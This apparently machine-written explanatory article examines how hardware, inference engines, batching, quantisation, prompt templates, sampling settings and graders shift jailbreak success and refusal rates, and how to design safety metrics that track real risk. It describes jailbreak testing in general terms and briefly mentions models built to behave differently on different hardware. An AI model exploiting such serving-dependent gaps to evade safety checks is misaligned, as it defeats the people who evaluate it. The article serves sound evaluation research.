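# Testing whether AI safety metrics ignore hardware, serving and sampling settings and still detect real changes in risk

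## What safety metrics measure and why the same model can score differently

A safety metric is a number computed from an AI model's outputs and used as evidence of how risky the model is. Developers publish these numbers when they release a language model, and outside testers use them to compare models or check whether a new safeguard works. Testers usually send the model a few hundred requests that it should refuse and count how often it complies. *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (Maple, Yucel and colleagues, 2026) used this method with 264 harmful requests and eight models whose weights anyone can download. The models gave unsafe answers to 11.08% of the plain requests, and to 18.65% when the testers rewrote the requests with known jailbreaks, which are ways of wording a prompt to get around a model's safeguards.

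A figure like that depends on the model's weights, which are the learned numbers produced by training, and on the hardware, software and settings used to run them. Readers tend to attribute it to the weights alone. In *The Silent Hyperparameter*, Pape, Evertz and Schönherr (2026) kept the weights fixed and found that jailbreak success against one model differed by 8.9 percentage points between the programs that ran it. A metric can also have the opposite fault and stay the same after the model has become more dangerous, for instance because none of the test prompts covers the danger that grew.

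### From prompt to score

Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) give the example of a request for help building a phishing website in *Comparison requires valid measurement*. Before such a request reaches the model, software wraps it in a prompt template, which marks where the user's turn begins and ends and often puts a system prompt (a standing instruction from the operator) in front. This wrapping can change how often an attack succeeds. In *LLM-Safety Evaluations Lack Robustness*, Beyer, Xhonneux and colleagues (2025) attacked Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a small open model from Meta, with an automated search for prompts that break its safeguards. The attack succeeded on 77% of requests under the template that Meta recommends, 85% under the default template of a popular software library, and 47% when the testers left out the system message.

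A tokeniser then cuts the wrapped text into tokens, the words and word fragments that the model works with. Some serving software adds an extra token at this stage. Ollama, a program for running models locally, put an extra start-of-text token in front of every prompt even after Pape and colleagues set it to pass the text through raw.

The model then runs the tokens through its layers, using its weights to compute a score, called a logit, for every token that could come next. This takes billions of multiplications and additions, and the hardware and most of the serving software affect how they are carried out. The inference engine is the software that runs a trained model. Common ones include vLLM, SGLang and llama.cpp, and Pape and colleagues counted 200 as of January 2026. To keep the processors busy, a server usually computes several requests together as a batch, so the phishing request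 may be processed alongside another user's unrelated request. Operators may also apply quantisation, which means storing or computing the model's numbers with fewer bits. This saves memory and time but makes the arithmetic less precise. The serving stack is everything that turns weights into answers: hardware, inference engine, numerical precision, batching, prompt template and defaults.

Computers round, and the rounding depends on the order of the additions, so all of this changes the last digits of the logits, even though it shouldn't. *A Paired Testing Protocol for Batch-Conditioned Refusal Robustness in LLM Serving* (2026) draws on earlier studies of how the output can vary even when the prompt, the weights and the nominal sampling settings are the same.

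The engine next turns logits into probabilities and picks a token. Temperature is the setting that controls how random the pick is. If z(i) is the logit of token i and T the temperature, the probability of that token is

p(i) = exp(z(i)/T) / Σ exp(z(j)/T),

where the sum runs over all possible tokens. Suppose that only two tokens are in serious contention for the first word of the answer: "I", which would open a refusal, and "Sure", which would open a set of instructions. Let "I" lead by one logit. At temperature 1 the engine picks "I" about 73% of the time, at 0.5 about 88%, and at 2 about 62%. At temperature zero it always takes the likeliest token, which engineers call greedy decoding, and the model refuses every time.

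Greedy decoding removes the randomness of sampling but not rounding errors. If the refusal token leads "Sure" by only a thousandth of a logit, a rounding error of two thousandths in the wrong direction makes "Sure" the most likely token, and under greedy decoding the model no longer refuses. At temperature 1, the same error changes the chance of a refusal by about a twentieth of a percentage point, which is too small to notice, but the token is still chosen at random.

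The engine adds the chosen token to the text and repeats the calculation for the next one. A 300-token answer takes 300 such choices, and each depends on all the earlier ones, so a single different token near the start can change the rest of the answer. Generation stops when the model produces an end marker or the answer reaches a token limit set by the tester. That limit can greatly affect the score. *Inference for Reasoning Models* (Verma, 2026) tested one model, Qwen3-8B, on 1,319 school mathematics problems. The model got 0.08% right with a limit of 8 tokens, which cut off every answer, and 93.18% right with a limit of 1,024 tokens.

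A grader, which can be a rule, a classifier or a language model, then labels the finished answer. Maple and colleagues used a group of language models working in stages. The group checks for a refusal, decodes any cipher in the answer, and then gives two marks from 0 to 2, one for how far the answer treats the harmful act as acceptable and one for how much practical help it gives. In most hazard categories, a 2 on either mark makes the answer a violation. Because this grader consists of language models running on a server, hardware, serving software and sampling settings can affect the result again at this stage.

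The last step is an average. Chouldechova and colleagues write the system's answer to a prompt P as L(P; φ), where φ stands for the configuration: system prompt, temperature, token limit and whatever else governs the output. J is the grader, which returns 1 for a harmful answer and 0 otherwise. For the simplest case, one answer to each of n prompts, the reported score is

score = (1/n) × Σ J(L(P; φ); P).

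The weights are part of L and are only one of the inputs to the sum. Changing φ or J can change the sum without any retraining. Chouldechova and colleagues add that J is only a proxy for the standard the tester cares about, such as an expert's ruling on whether the answer breaks a policy. The score therefore estimates the probability that an attack of a stated kind succeeds by that standard.

### What the common metrics count

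When the prompts are adversarial and the label is "harmful", the average is the attack success rate, which is the share of adversarial prompts that draw a harmful answer. A lower rate is safer. Papers calculate this rate in different ways. Maple and colleagues divide harmful answers by all answers. The formula in Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026), *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, allows several attempts at each request and counts the request as a success if any attempt works. Suppose a tester tries ten requests five times each and gets one harmful answer on each of four requests. The same 50 answers give a rate of 8% (4 in 50) when counted by answer and 40% (4 in 10) when counted by request. *AISafetyBenchExplorer* (2026), a catalogue of safety benchmarks, reports that metrics with the same familiar name often differ in their units, graders and ways of averaging, and treats this as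 a failure mode in its own right.

Refusal rate is the share of harmful requests that the model declines. For clear-cut answers, it is one minus the attack success rate. Many answers are less clear, because a model may condemn phishing and then explain how to do it, or agree to help and produce nothing useful. Maple and colleagues therefore treat refusal as an intermediate signal and judge the content separately. They also advise reading safety scores alongside capability scores, because "a system that does nothing is vacuously safe". For example, a model that refuses every request, including harmless ones, has a perfect refusal rate.

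Dangerous-capability scores measure what the model could do for someone who had its full cooperation. The tester sets tasks in a hazardous field, such as breaking into a computer system, and reports the share that the model completes. Here a high score is worrying, which reverses how a botched test should be read. A token limit like Verma's, too short for the model to finish its work, would push the score towards zero and make the model look safer than it is.

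### Two requirements

All these metrics have to meet the same two requirements. A metric should respond to real changes in risk, and it should not respond to nuisance settings, which are test conditions irrelevant to what the score is meant to show. Nguyen and colleagues ask for both in methods of judging jailbreaks. *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* (2026) lists them as sensitivity and invariance, along with the practical requirement that the metric be efficient to compute.

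Ryan, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *AutoMetrics*, turned the pair into formulas for metrics of text quality. They took a set of outputs and made two altered versions of each, one deliberately worse and one merely reworded. They then calculated

stability = 1 − average of |score(original) − score(reworded)|

sensitivity = share of outputs for which score(worse) < score(original).

A safety metric that reported 5% unsafe answers for every model under every condition would have a stability of 1, the best possible value, because its scores would never differ. It would also be useless, with a sensitivity of 0, because it would never give a worse output a worse score. A precise metric can be useless too. Chouldechova and colleagues imagine a test that calls an answer undesirable if it contains the word "hibiscus". Any two graders would agree on every label, but the total would have nothing to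 do with safety.

A metric that responds to both real changes in risk and changes in hardware or serving settings is no better than one that responds to neither. For example, suppose a metric measures the share of answers whose wording differs from a stored set. It would jump if someone retrained the model to comply with criminals, but also if the graphics card changed or heavier traffic made the batches larger. A safety team could not tell from the metric which of these had happened.

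The formulas need some adaptation before they fit safety work. Ryan and colleagues altered finished texts, but a safety tester has to alter the model, or the conditions under which it runs, and measure the effect on the score. Their sensitivity formula also counts only the direction of a change, while a safety metric has to change by enough to act on. If someone removed all of a model's refusals and the unsafe rate rose from 5.0% to 5.1%, the metric would have moved in the right direction, but nobody would act on the result.

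Real results can leave it unclear whether a metric is tracking risk. Three of the five larger models in the MLCommons benchmark gave fewer unsafe answers under attack than without one. Maple and colleagues suggest that the models may be robust, may have failed to understand the rewritten prompts, or may have refused because the prompts looked like jailbreaks, or that the grader or the sampling may have distorted the count. All of these explanations fit the lower count, but not all of them mean less risk.

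Safety metrics can't realistically be perfectly stable. In the audits that *ASSERT* (2026) describes, rerunning a fixed test changed the reported rate by a few points. For most of the safety concepts in the study, at least one reasonable change to the measurement shifted the rate by more than rerunning did. Changing the grader had this effect most consistently.

### Equal scores, different failures

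An average score can stay the same even when many of the individual results change. Suppose a tester sends the same ten harmful prompts to the same model twice, the second time on a different server.

| Prompt | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 | Unsafe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Run A | safe | **unsafe** | safe | safe | safe | safe | **unsafe** | safe | safe | safe | 20% |
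| Run B | safe | safe | safe | **unsafe** | safe | safe | safe | safe | **unsafe** | safe | 20% |

Both runs score 20% unsafe, but no prompt is unsafe in both. A flip is a change in a prompt's label between two conditions, and there are four here. If b is the number of prompts that went from safe to unsafe, c is the number that went from unsafe to safe, and n is the total, then the score changes by (b − c)/n, which is zero. The share of prompts that flipped is (b + c)/n, which is 40%.

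The flips may not matter to someone who needs only the overall rate. But a developer who patches the model against prompts 2 and 7 has fixed none of the failures on the second server. If prompts 2 and 7 concern defamation and prompts 4 and 9 concern weapons, the two runs show different risks but get the same score, because the average gives every prompt the same weight.

Pape and colleagues found the same pattern on mathematics problems. One reasoning model scored 16.60 points lower on Ollama than on the reference software, but its answers differed on 27.37% of the questions. They point out that two engines can reach identical accuracy while getting different questions right. Only a paired test, which compares two conditions prompt by prompt, reveals this, and the tester has to keep the label for every prompt as well as the total.

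The ten prompts in this example would be far too few for a real test. A confidence interval is a range around a measured rate, calculated by a method that would capture the true rate in a stated share of repeated tests, usually 95%. For two unsafe answers in ten, the standard exact method gives an interval from 2.5% to 55.6%. Beyer and colleagues calculate that even 75 successes in 150 prompts, a common size for jailbreak datasets, gives an interval from 41.7% to 58.3%. The minimum detectable effect is the smallest true change that a test of a given size would usually find. If it is 15 percentage points, a test that finds no difference between servers could easily have missed a difference of ten points.

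## Deciding which settings should not change the score

Before checking whether two servers give different scores, someone has to decide whether the scores should differ. Suppose a person asks a company's hosted model for help with a phishing website, and the company's content filter rejects the request before it reaches the model. Zhu, Sun and colleagues (2026) name Microsoft's Azure as a service that may block requests this way in *"LLM Agent Performance" Is Not a Single Evaluation Target*. The filter should lower the attack success rate if the claim is that the service is safe, because the filter is part of the service. But a tester making a claim about the model's weights learns nothing from the blocked request, because the model never answered it.

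Whether a setting is a nuisance depends on the claim being tested. Zhu and colleagues write about agents, models that use tools to work through a task in many steps, but their method works for any safety score. The tester draws a boundary around the thing under test, then either holds each setting outside it at a stated value or varies it according to a plan written beforehand. Any other difference that affects the score is a confound, because the tester can't separate its effect from that of the thing under test.

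### Three claims and what each requires

A developer choosing between two models, or reporting that new safety training worked, claims that one set of weights is safer than another. This claim covers only the weights, so the developer must test both models at the same temperature, with the same number of attempts and on the same type of GPU, the processor that does most of the arithmetic. The scores may be wrong for any real service, but the comparison is still valid if the error is the same for both models. Only the difference between the models has to persist when the settings change.

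The choice of engine can reverse the difference between two models. On a set of hard science questions, Pape and colleagues found that the small model Qwen3 4B beat a distilled version of DeepSeek R1 by 35.86% to 33.33% on the reference software but lost by 35.35% to 35.86% on another engine, LMDeploy. The order of the models stayed the same in the other 19 combinations of engine and benchmark, as expected, since most of the models were far apart. A comparison on one engine supports only the claim that a model is safer on that engine. To call it safer without that qualification, the tester has to run both models on several engines and average the results. Pape and colleagues saw a similar spread between engines on a second type of GPU and attributed it to software, so a tester with a small budget should vary the engine first.

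An average can still mislead if each model does well on a different engine. *How much of a measured AI preference is the model* (2026) offers a way to check, which its researchers devised for different methods of asking models about their preferences. They split the variation in the results into components and calculated how much of it depended on the pairing of a model with a method. Adapted to engines and a single safety score, the ratio would be

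dependence = V(model × engine) / [V(model × engine) + V(model)],

where V(model) is the variance due to differences between models that hold on every engine, and V(model × engine) is the variance due to particular pairings. If V(model) is 4 and V(model × engine) is 1, the ratio is 0.2 and the average ranking means something. If the two are the other way round, the ratio is 0.8 and the scores mostly describe pairings.

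The tester also has to say which engines the average represents. In generalizability theory, a branch of test theory that divides the variation in scores by source, a condition is fixed if the conclusions apply only to the versions tested, and random if those versions represent a larger set, called the universe of generalization. *Evaluating Nonuniform Dependability Across Response Conditions* (2026), a study of software that marks essays, generalised over writing tasks but only within one kind of timed task. It also left out a condition that varies in research but not in operational marking. A safety tester can limit a claim in the same way, for instance to current versions of the engines that large providers use. Two engines would be a small sample of the 200 that Pape and colleagues counted.

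Quantisation is a special case because it changes the values of a model's weights, so the compressed copy is in effect another set of weights. A comparison of two released models should use each at the precision in which its developers released it.

The claim "This deployed service is safe as served" covers the whole serving stack and any filters, so the tester copies these from production. Users don't normally choose which GPU handles their request, so the right figure is an average weighted by traffic. If 90% of requests go to a type of GPU on which 2% of answers are harmful, and 10% go to one on which 12% are, the service's rate is 3%. If customers can pick the data centre, and with it the GPU, an attacker can pick the worse one, and the average understates how often that attacker can get harmful answers. Similarly, testing at the default temperature is enough unless the service lets users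 change it. The number of attempts should match the number the service allows before blocking a user, since an attacker who fails once can try again.

"No user who controls the settings can get harm from these weights" is the claim that matters for a model anyone can download. Here no setting is a nuisance, because the user can change them all. In the notation of Chouldechova and colleagues, the tester wants

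worst-case rate = (1/n) × Σ max J(L(P; φ)ₖ; P),

where the maximum runs over every configuration φ in the search and every attempt k, so one harmful answer is enough.

This search requires many answers and can never be complete. Two types of GPU, five engines, three levels of quantisation, four temperatures and ten attempts give 1,200 answers per prompt, or 316,800 for the 264 requests in the MLCommons benchmark. One confirmed harmful answer is enough to refute the claim, but testing cannot prove it, because an untested engine might behave differently. Taking the maximum also magnifies grading errors. If a grader wrongly flags one harmless answer in 100, independently each time, nearly every prompt will have at least one "harmful" answer among its 1,200, however safe the model is. A person therefore has to check the answers that the grader flags.

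| Setting | These weights are safer than those | This deployed service is safe as served | No user who controls the settings can get harm from these weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPU type | Hold fixed, the same for both models | Average over the types in use, weighted by traffic | Search for the worst case |
| Engine | Average over a named set, with both models on each engine | Hold fixed at the production version | Search for the worst case |
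| Quantisation | Hold fixed at the released precision | Hold fixed at the production precision | Search for the worst case, including compressed copies |
| Temperature | Hold fixed, and average over repeated samples | Hold fixed at the default; search the permitted range if users can change it | Search for the worst case |
| Number of attempts | Hold fixed, the same for both models | Hold fixed at the number the service allows | Search up to a stated budget |

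A score for one column cannot replace a score for another. Chouldechova and colleagues found a published comparison between one attack's best result from 392 answers per prompt and another attack's result from a single answer.

### Measurement invariance

Psychologists face a similar problem when they compare groups of people. A mathematics test full of long word problems may give slow readers lower scores than fast readers of the same mathematical ability. Mellenbergh and Meredith gave the statistical definition of a test without this fault. Among people with the same true level of the trait, the distribution of scores must be the same in every group. With risk in place of the trait and the test setting in place of the group, the condition is

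P(score | risk, setting) = P(score | risk).

The vertical bar means "given". If the condition holds, knowing the engine or the GPU does not help someone who already knows the risk predict the score. *Position* (2025), which argues against giving AI systems tests made for humans, treats measurement invariance as necessary for any valid comparison between populations.

The condition rules out only score changes that don't reflect a change in risk, so applying it depends on how "risk" is defined. If risk is defined as a property of the weights, it is the same on every engine, and the 8.9-point gap in jailbreak success that Pape and colleagues measured violates invariance. If risk is defined as what a user of a particular server could obtain, the gap may accurately reflect a real difference in risk.

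Sočan (2026), in *Beyond Scalar Invariance*, calls the full definition overly restrictive and difficult to check against data. Researchers usually settle for a weaker version, in which only the expected score has to match:

E(score | risk, setting) = E(score | risk).

Under this version, scores may vary more on one server than on another, as long as the average over many runs is the same for the same risk. That is usually enough for comparing group averages, but not for inferring risk from a single score, as readers of safety reports usually have to do.

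Sočan's formulas show that the same score can imply different levels of risk on two servers if one is noisier. Suppose a tester scores a large group of models on each server, and the two groups have the same average risk. Real differences in risk account for 90% of the variation in scores on the first server and 60% on the second, and the rest is noise. Under Sočan's linear model, a model that scores two units above average has an expected risk 1.8 units above average if it was tested on the first server, but only 1.2 units above if it was tested on the second, where more of the high score is likely to be noise. Estimating those percentages requires scores from many models, and safety testers often have only a few.

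Nobody can observe risk directly. When a trait is hidden, researchers often substitute a second observed measure and check whether the score relates to it in the same way in every group. In *Inferential conditions in the statistical detection of measurement bias*, Millsap and Meredith (1992) concluded that this is legitimate only under restrictive conditions, and that studies relying only on observed measures generally cannot establish either bias or its absence. In safety work, a tester might check an attack success rate against a second benchmark that uses the same grader. If a new server shortens the answers and the grader misgrades short answers, both scores will shift together, and comparing them will not reveal the error.

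For a claim about weights, the tester can hold the risk fixed without measuring it by running the same weights file on every server. This doesn't work for a claim about a service, because moving to another server may change the risk. The tester then needs people to judge the answers by the standard that the metric is meant to represent. Their judgement is also an observed measure with its own errors, but they are less likely to make the same mistakes as an automatic grader.

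### What a changed label can mean

Suppose a tester sends 200 harmful prompts to the same weights on two servers, and 30 of the labels differ. This has three possible explanations, which call for different responses.

The behaviour may be the same, with only the labels different. Chouldechova and colleagues show how grading errors produce this result. If α is the true share of harmful answers, TPR the share of harmful answers that the grader catches and FPR the share of harmless answers that it wrongly flags, then

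expected score = TPR × α + FPR × (1 − α).

In their example, two systems each give harmful answers half of the time, and the grader judges about 80% of each system's answers correctly, yet the expected scores differ. The first system's expected score is 60% because the grader catches 90% of its harmful answers and wrongly flags 30% of its harmless ones. The second system's is 46% because those rates are 76% and 16%. A server that lengthens answers or cuts them short could shift a grader's error rates in the same way, even if the model's weights stay the same.

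*Safety Under Scaffolding* (Gringras, 2026) gives an example of a label effect. The main grader was a language model. Rescoring the same answers with a keyword rule for spotting refusals would have created, reversed or overstated four of the paper's five exploratory findings. Switching questions between multiple-choice and open-ended formats also moved safety scores by about 5 to 20 points. The two formats needed different scoring methods, so Gringras attributes this gap to measurement rather than a change in the model's underlying safety.

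Such effects can be large and mostly in one direction. *Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent* (2026) describes a cybersecurity benchmark whose paper specified sampling at temperature 1.0 while its released code used greedy decoding. One model's score differed by 40 points between the two settings. Correctness changed on 274 of 500 questions, which implies about 237 changes in one direction and 37 in the other. The researchers link the gap to how well the model followed the required answer format, so much of it may come from answers that the scoring code couldn't read.

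Alternatively, individual answers may have changed while the underlying harmful rate stayed the same. When Verma switched only the attention backend, the routine that computes how the tokens in a text relate to one another, the text changed on 39% to 55% of prompts. Many of these changes don't affect the label, and those that do may largely cancel out. Suppose 18 of the 30 prompts went from safe to harmful and 12 went the other way. That adds 6 harmful answers out of 200, so the score rises by 3 points. If each flip were equally likely to go either way, the typical gap between the two counts would be about √30, or 5.5, so chance could easily explain the rise. A metric meant to show the overall rate should treat these servers as equal.

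The same flips matter to a user who can switch servers. If another 20 prompts draw harmful answers on both servers, the harmful rate is 16% on the first and 19% on the second. A user who tries both gets harmful answers to 50 of the 200 prompts, or 25%.

The remaining possibility is that the harmful rate really has changed on that server. Suppose the answers to 27 prompts changed from safe to harmful and only 3 changed the other way, raising the harmful rate by 12 percentage points, and people who read the 30 pairs of answers agree with the labels. Chance would very rarely produce such a split. Users of the second server face more risk, so the metric should change.

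The 8.9-point gap in jailbreak success looks like a real change of this kind, because Pape and colleagues varied only the engine, but grading may account for some of it. The same model's answers on a science benchmark were over 9,000 tokens shorter on one engine than on the reference software, and Chouldechova and colleagues cite evidence that measured attack success varies with answer length, plausibly because graders make different errors on long and short answers. Pape and colleagues also cite researchers who built models that behave differently on different hardware, so a tester cannot assume that changing the hardware is harmless.

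### Standard settings or deployment settings

Evaluators disagree about whether to test every model in one standard set-up or each model as its users will meet it. The strongest reason to standardise is that readers can then attribute differences in score to the models. Zhu and colleagues imagine two models that score 62 and 58 on the same benchmark. If each developer supplied its own set-up, the four-point difference might come from the prompts, the engine or the tools. Zhu and colleagues accept that a result from a standard set-up is not guaranteed to hold in others.

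Identical settings can also put some models at a disadvantage. *Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent* describes a cybersecurity benchmark whose official settings stopped generation at the first line break. Qwen3.6 writes out its reasoning before it answers, so it was cut off during the reasoning and never answered. When the researchers let it finish and removed the reasoning before scoring, its score rose by 85.9 points.

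The strongest reason to test a model on the stack that serves it to users is that they use the model only there. Pape and colleagues warn of a "deployment gap", in which a developer checks a model's safety on reference software, then serves it on a faster engine where it may behave differently. Gringras found large shifts when he changed the scaffold, the software around a model that divides up a task and combines the results. One scaffold, which split each question among several calls to the model, lowered Claude Opus 4.6's safety score on a test of sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) by 16.8 points and raised Llama 4's by 18.8. He concludes that testers must check each configuration. But part of the shift may be a measurement effect, because the scaffold changed the question by leaving the multiple-choice options out of most calls.

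Matching also makes models harder to compare. If two developers each test on their own stack, outsiders can't tell whether a better score comes from a safer model or a more favourable set-up. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's *Best Practice* recommends grading answers the same way in every comparison and choosing how far to standardise the settings that generate them based on the evaluation's goal.

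Much of the dispute goes away once the evaluator has stated the claim, because a comparison of weights needs common settings and a claim about a service needs the settings that service uses. It is still unclear how often a ranking from the standard set-up holds in deployment. The 19 unchanged orderings out of 20 are encouraging, but they come from tests of knowledge, mathematics and coding, on models that mostly differed widely. Gringras estimated the reliability of a combined safety score at 0.251 on a scale from 0 to 1, with a 95% confidence interval from 0 to 0.879, which is too wide to answer this question. Until better evidence exists, a developer can use standard settings to choose between models that are far apart, but should base the decision to release on tests of the stack it will serve. Running the chosen model on both the standard set-up and that stack, with the same prompts and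 grader, would show how well the standard score carries over.

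## How hardware and batching change a model's answers

A server often gives different answers to the same prompt even under greedy decoding, which should make them identical. Thinking Machines Lab, an AI company, showed this in *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, published in September 2025. The lab sent Qwen3-235B, a large open model, the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times and collected 1,000 tokens of each answer. It got 80 different answers, and the most common one appeared 78 times. All 1,000 answers began with the same 102 tokens. At the 103rd, 992 of them began to give Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and the other 8 as "New York City".

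The model gave different answers to the same prompt, with the same weights and temperature, because the server added the same numbers in a different order.

### Rounding and the order of addition

Computers store a model's numbers in floating-point formats, which keep a fixed number of significant digits and round off the rest. BF16, a 16-bit format commonly used for language models, keeps so few digits that the next number it can represent after 1 is about 1.0078. In *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?*, Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025) show how this rounding affects the sum of 0.0016, 0.0027 and 1, which is exactly 1.0043.

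- Adding the two small numbers first gives 0.0043. Adding 1 gives 1.0043, which is slightly closer to 1.0078 than to 1, so the result is 1.0078.
- Adding 0.0016 to 1 first gives 1.0016, which rounds to 1. Adding 0.0027 gives 1.0027, which also rounds to 1, so the result is 1.

In the second order, each small number is lost because it is too small to change the total on its own. FP32, a 32-bit format, gives the same answer in both orders here, although order can still change the result of other sums. Longer sums have more possible results. Thinking Machines Lab took eight numbers whose true total is zero, added them in 10,000 random orders, and got 102 different totals. A language model computes sums with thousands of terms in every layer for every token.

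### Why the order changes

A kernel is a small program that carries out one operation, such as multiplying two matrices, on a GPU. Most of its work is long sums, which it divides among the GPU's many cores. When the batch is large, the kernel can give each core whole sums to compute. When the batch is small, that would leave cores idle, so a fast kernel splits each sum into pieces, gives them to different cores and adds the partial totals at the end. Both methods are correct, but they add the numbers in a different order and so round differently. Batch size depends on how many other people are using the server at that moment.

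Thinking Machines Lab found that changing the batch size can change the result of a matrix multiplication on a GPU. A row of numbers multiplied alone gave a different output from the same row multiplied along with 2,047 others. Engineers often attribute varying answers to concurrency, on the theory that cores finish at unpredictable times and the GPU adds their results in order of arrival. But the lab points out that the operations a model uses to produce answers normally don't add results that way. When it repeated one matrix multiplication 1,000 times with the cores running concurrently, every result was identical to the last bit. A server that receives exactly the same set of requests should therefore return exactly the same answers, but a user controls only their own request, so their answer can still vary with the other requests in the batch.

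The best evidence for the lab's explanation is that all 1,000 answers about Feynman were identical once it replaced the kernels with versions that add numbers in the same order at every batch size.

A model's answers can change even when the batch size does not. In *BlockLock*, Qi, Reviriego and colleagues (2026) ran one prompt repeatedly on an NVIDIA H100 data-centre GPU, with nothing else in the batch, and got two or three different texts, depending on the serving method. The variation stopped when they switched off the default attention routine, from NVIDIA's cuDNN library. A tester who wants to measure the effect of batch size should therefore first rerun an identical batch several times to check whether the server gives the same output each time.

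The type of GPU affects the order too, because the software picks different kernels for different chips. Cooper, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures*, ran seven matrix multiplications with identical inputs on three NVIDIA GPUs (an A100, an L40S and an H100). With NVIDIA's standard library at 32-bit precision, none of the seven gave the same bits on all three. Recent GPUs also have special units for multiplying blocks of numbers, and each generation rounds intermediate results differently, in ways NVIDIA doesn't officially document. If a calculation uses these units, fixing the order in software is not enough to make the results match across generations.

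Large models often run on several GPUs. Each GPU computes part of a sum and the parts are then added together, so moving from two GPUs to four divides the sum differently. Xin, Feng and colleagues (2026) add in *Detent* that an engine's method for combining these parts may depend on how much data the batch contains. They also show that a prefix cache, which stores work already done on the beginning of a prompt so that the server doesn't have to repeat it, can regroup the additions. Safety benchmarks often put the same system prompt before every request, so a request that finds this text in the cache may get slightly different logits from one that doesn't.

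### From a rounding error to a different answer

A rounding error changes the chosen token only when two tokens are nearly tied. In an example from Yuan and colleagues, a model was choosing between "know" and "have". In one run "know" led by 49.75% to 43.91%, and in another "have" led by 46.65% to 46.64%. Qi and colleagues traced a similar reversal to a logit that changed from 24.625 to 24.5 at the 280th step of an answer. That difference of 0.125 is the smallest gap BF16 can represent between numbers of that size, so a single rounding can put any two tokens whose exact logits are closer than this in the wrong order.

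After two texts diverge, the wording can change completely while the final answer stays the same. Xin and colleagues gave two models the same 1,319 school mathematics problems 8 at a time, 64 at a time, and all at once. On the engine's standard settings, Qwen3-30B-A3B changed its text on 790 problems but its final answer on only 33. Llama-3.1-70B changed its text on 484 and its answer on 16. Qwen's overall accuracy stayed between 93.7% and 94.0%.

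Hardware and batching may affect refusals more than mathematics answers, because when two possible first words are almost equally likely, which one the model picks can determine whether it gives any explanation at all.

### Reasoning models on different hardware

Reasoning models write out long chains of thought before they answer, so they encounter more near-ties between possible next tokens. Yuan and colleagues compared two reasoning models with two ordinary models, all with 7 or 8 billion parameters (learned numbers). They ran each model with greedy decoding in 12 configurations, one for each combination of two GPU types (L40S and A100), two GPU counts (2 and 4) and three batch sizes (8, 16 and 32). The table gives the standard deviation of each model's accuracy across the 12 configurations, in percentage points, on two sets of mathematics problems.

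| Model | AIME'24, BF16 | AIME'24, FP32 | MATH500, BF16 | MATH500, FP32 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B (reasoning) | 9.15 | 0 | 1.04 | 0.12 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B (reasoning) | 4.60 | 0 | 1.59 | 0.23 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 1.71 | 0 | 0.83 | 0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 1.92 | 0 | 0.94 | 0.13 |

The 9.15 is a standard deviation, so the gap between the best and worst configurations was larger. But AIME'24 has only 30 problems, each worth 3.33 points, so 9.15 points is fewer than three problems. On MATH500, which has 500 problems, the same model's standard deviation was about one point. A safety benchmark with a few hundred prompts is closer in size to MATH500, but refusals may not vary as much as mathematics answers do.

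Answer length varied far more than accuracy. On AIME'24, the standard deviation of length for the same problem averaged 9,190 tokens for the Qwen reasoning model and 211 for the ordinary Qwen model. In a safety test with a token limit, an answer may therefore be cut off under one configuration but finish under another.

To separate the effects of the three settings, Yuan and colleagues measured how much the probability of the top token varied before the texts diverged. It tended to vary more with four GPUs than with two, more with small batches than with large ones, and slightly more on the A100 than on the L40S. As tentative explanations, they suggest that four GPUs allow numbers to be added in more orders, and that small batches need more sequential steps in which errors can build up. The comparison used one reasoning model and measured probabilities, not scores, so testers can't use it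 to predict which setting will change a safety metric most.

Higher precision removed nearly all of the variation. On MATH500, more than 90% of the Qwen reasoning model's answers diverged at some point between configurations in BF16, compared with 2.2% in FP32. Running everything in FP32 roughly doubles memory use and running time, so Yuan and colleagues built LayerCast, which stores the weights in BF16 but converts each to FP32 just before use and does all the arithmetic in FP32. With LayerCast, fewer than 3.4% of answers diverged, and memory use was 34% lower than with full FP32.

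LayerCast makes rounding errors too small to matter in most cases, but the GPUs still add numbers in different orders, so Cooper and colleagues call its reproducibility statistical. Their own system, ReproFuse, sets the order of addition from the shape of the problem alone and avoids the special multiplication units. In seven test multiplications, it produced identical bits on all three GPU types and ran 1.17 to 3.1 times as fast as LayerCast. It covers only the model's linear layers, which do most of the arithmetic, and leaves attention and some other operations to the engine.

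Cooper and colleagues also found a false alarm that any tester could encounter. The prompt template for Llama-3.2 inserts the current date. When a set of runs went past midnight, the prompts changed, and up to 37.6% of them seemed to give different answers on different GPUs when the answers would otherwise have matched. They held the date constant before making comparisons. Saving the exact tokens each server receives would let testers catch this kind of error.

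These remedies help more with claims about a model's weights than with claims about a service. If the service runs in BF16, its users get the BF16 answers, including those affected by near-ties.

### What batching does to refusals

*A Paired Testing Protocol for Batch-Conditioned Refusal Robustness in LLM Serving*, a workshop paper by independent researcher Sahil Kadadekar, combines four studies to measure how often batching turns a refusal into a harmful answer, which mathematics results can't show. All four studies used greedy decoding, so sampling could not explain a changed label.

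The first study tested three models with 1 to 3 billion parameters at batch sizes from 1 to 32. The safety prompts were harmful instructions, jailbreaks and questions that probe for bias. Kadadekar added questions about knowledge, reasoning and truthfulness as a control. If batching disturbed all answers equally, safety and capability labels would flip equally often. In 31,410 scored results, 0.51% of safety labels and 0.14% of capability labels flipped. In a smaller repeat, which used more prompts whose labels were likely to flip, the rates were 1.68% and 0.42%.

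Most of the candidate flips were grading errors. Manual review of 63 of them found only 17 genuine changes in behaviour. In many of the rest, the model refused both times in different words and the automatic grader mislabelled one of the refusals. The review lowered the estimated flip rate to about 0.16%, which is less than one changed label on average on a benchmark the size of MLCommons's, with 264 requests. That rate is also close to the uncorrected rate for capability, so grading errors may explain much of the apparent gap between safety and capability. The 0.16% is uncertain because only one person reviewed the labels.

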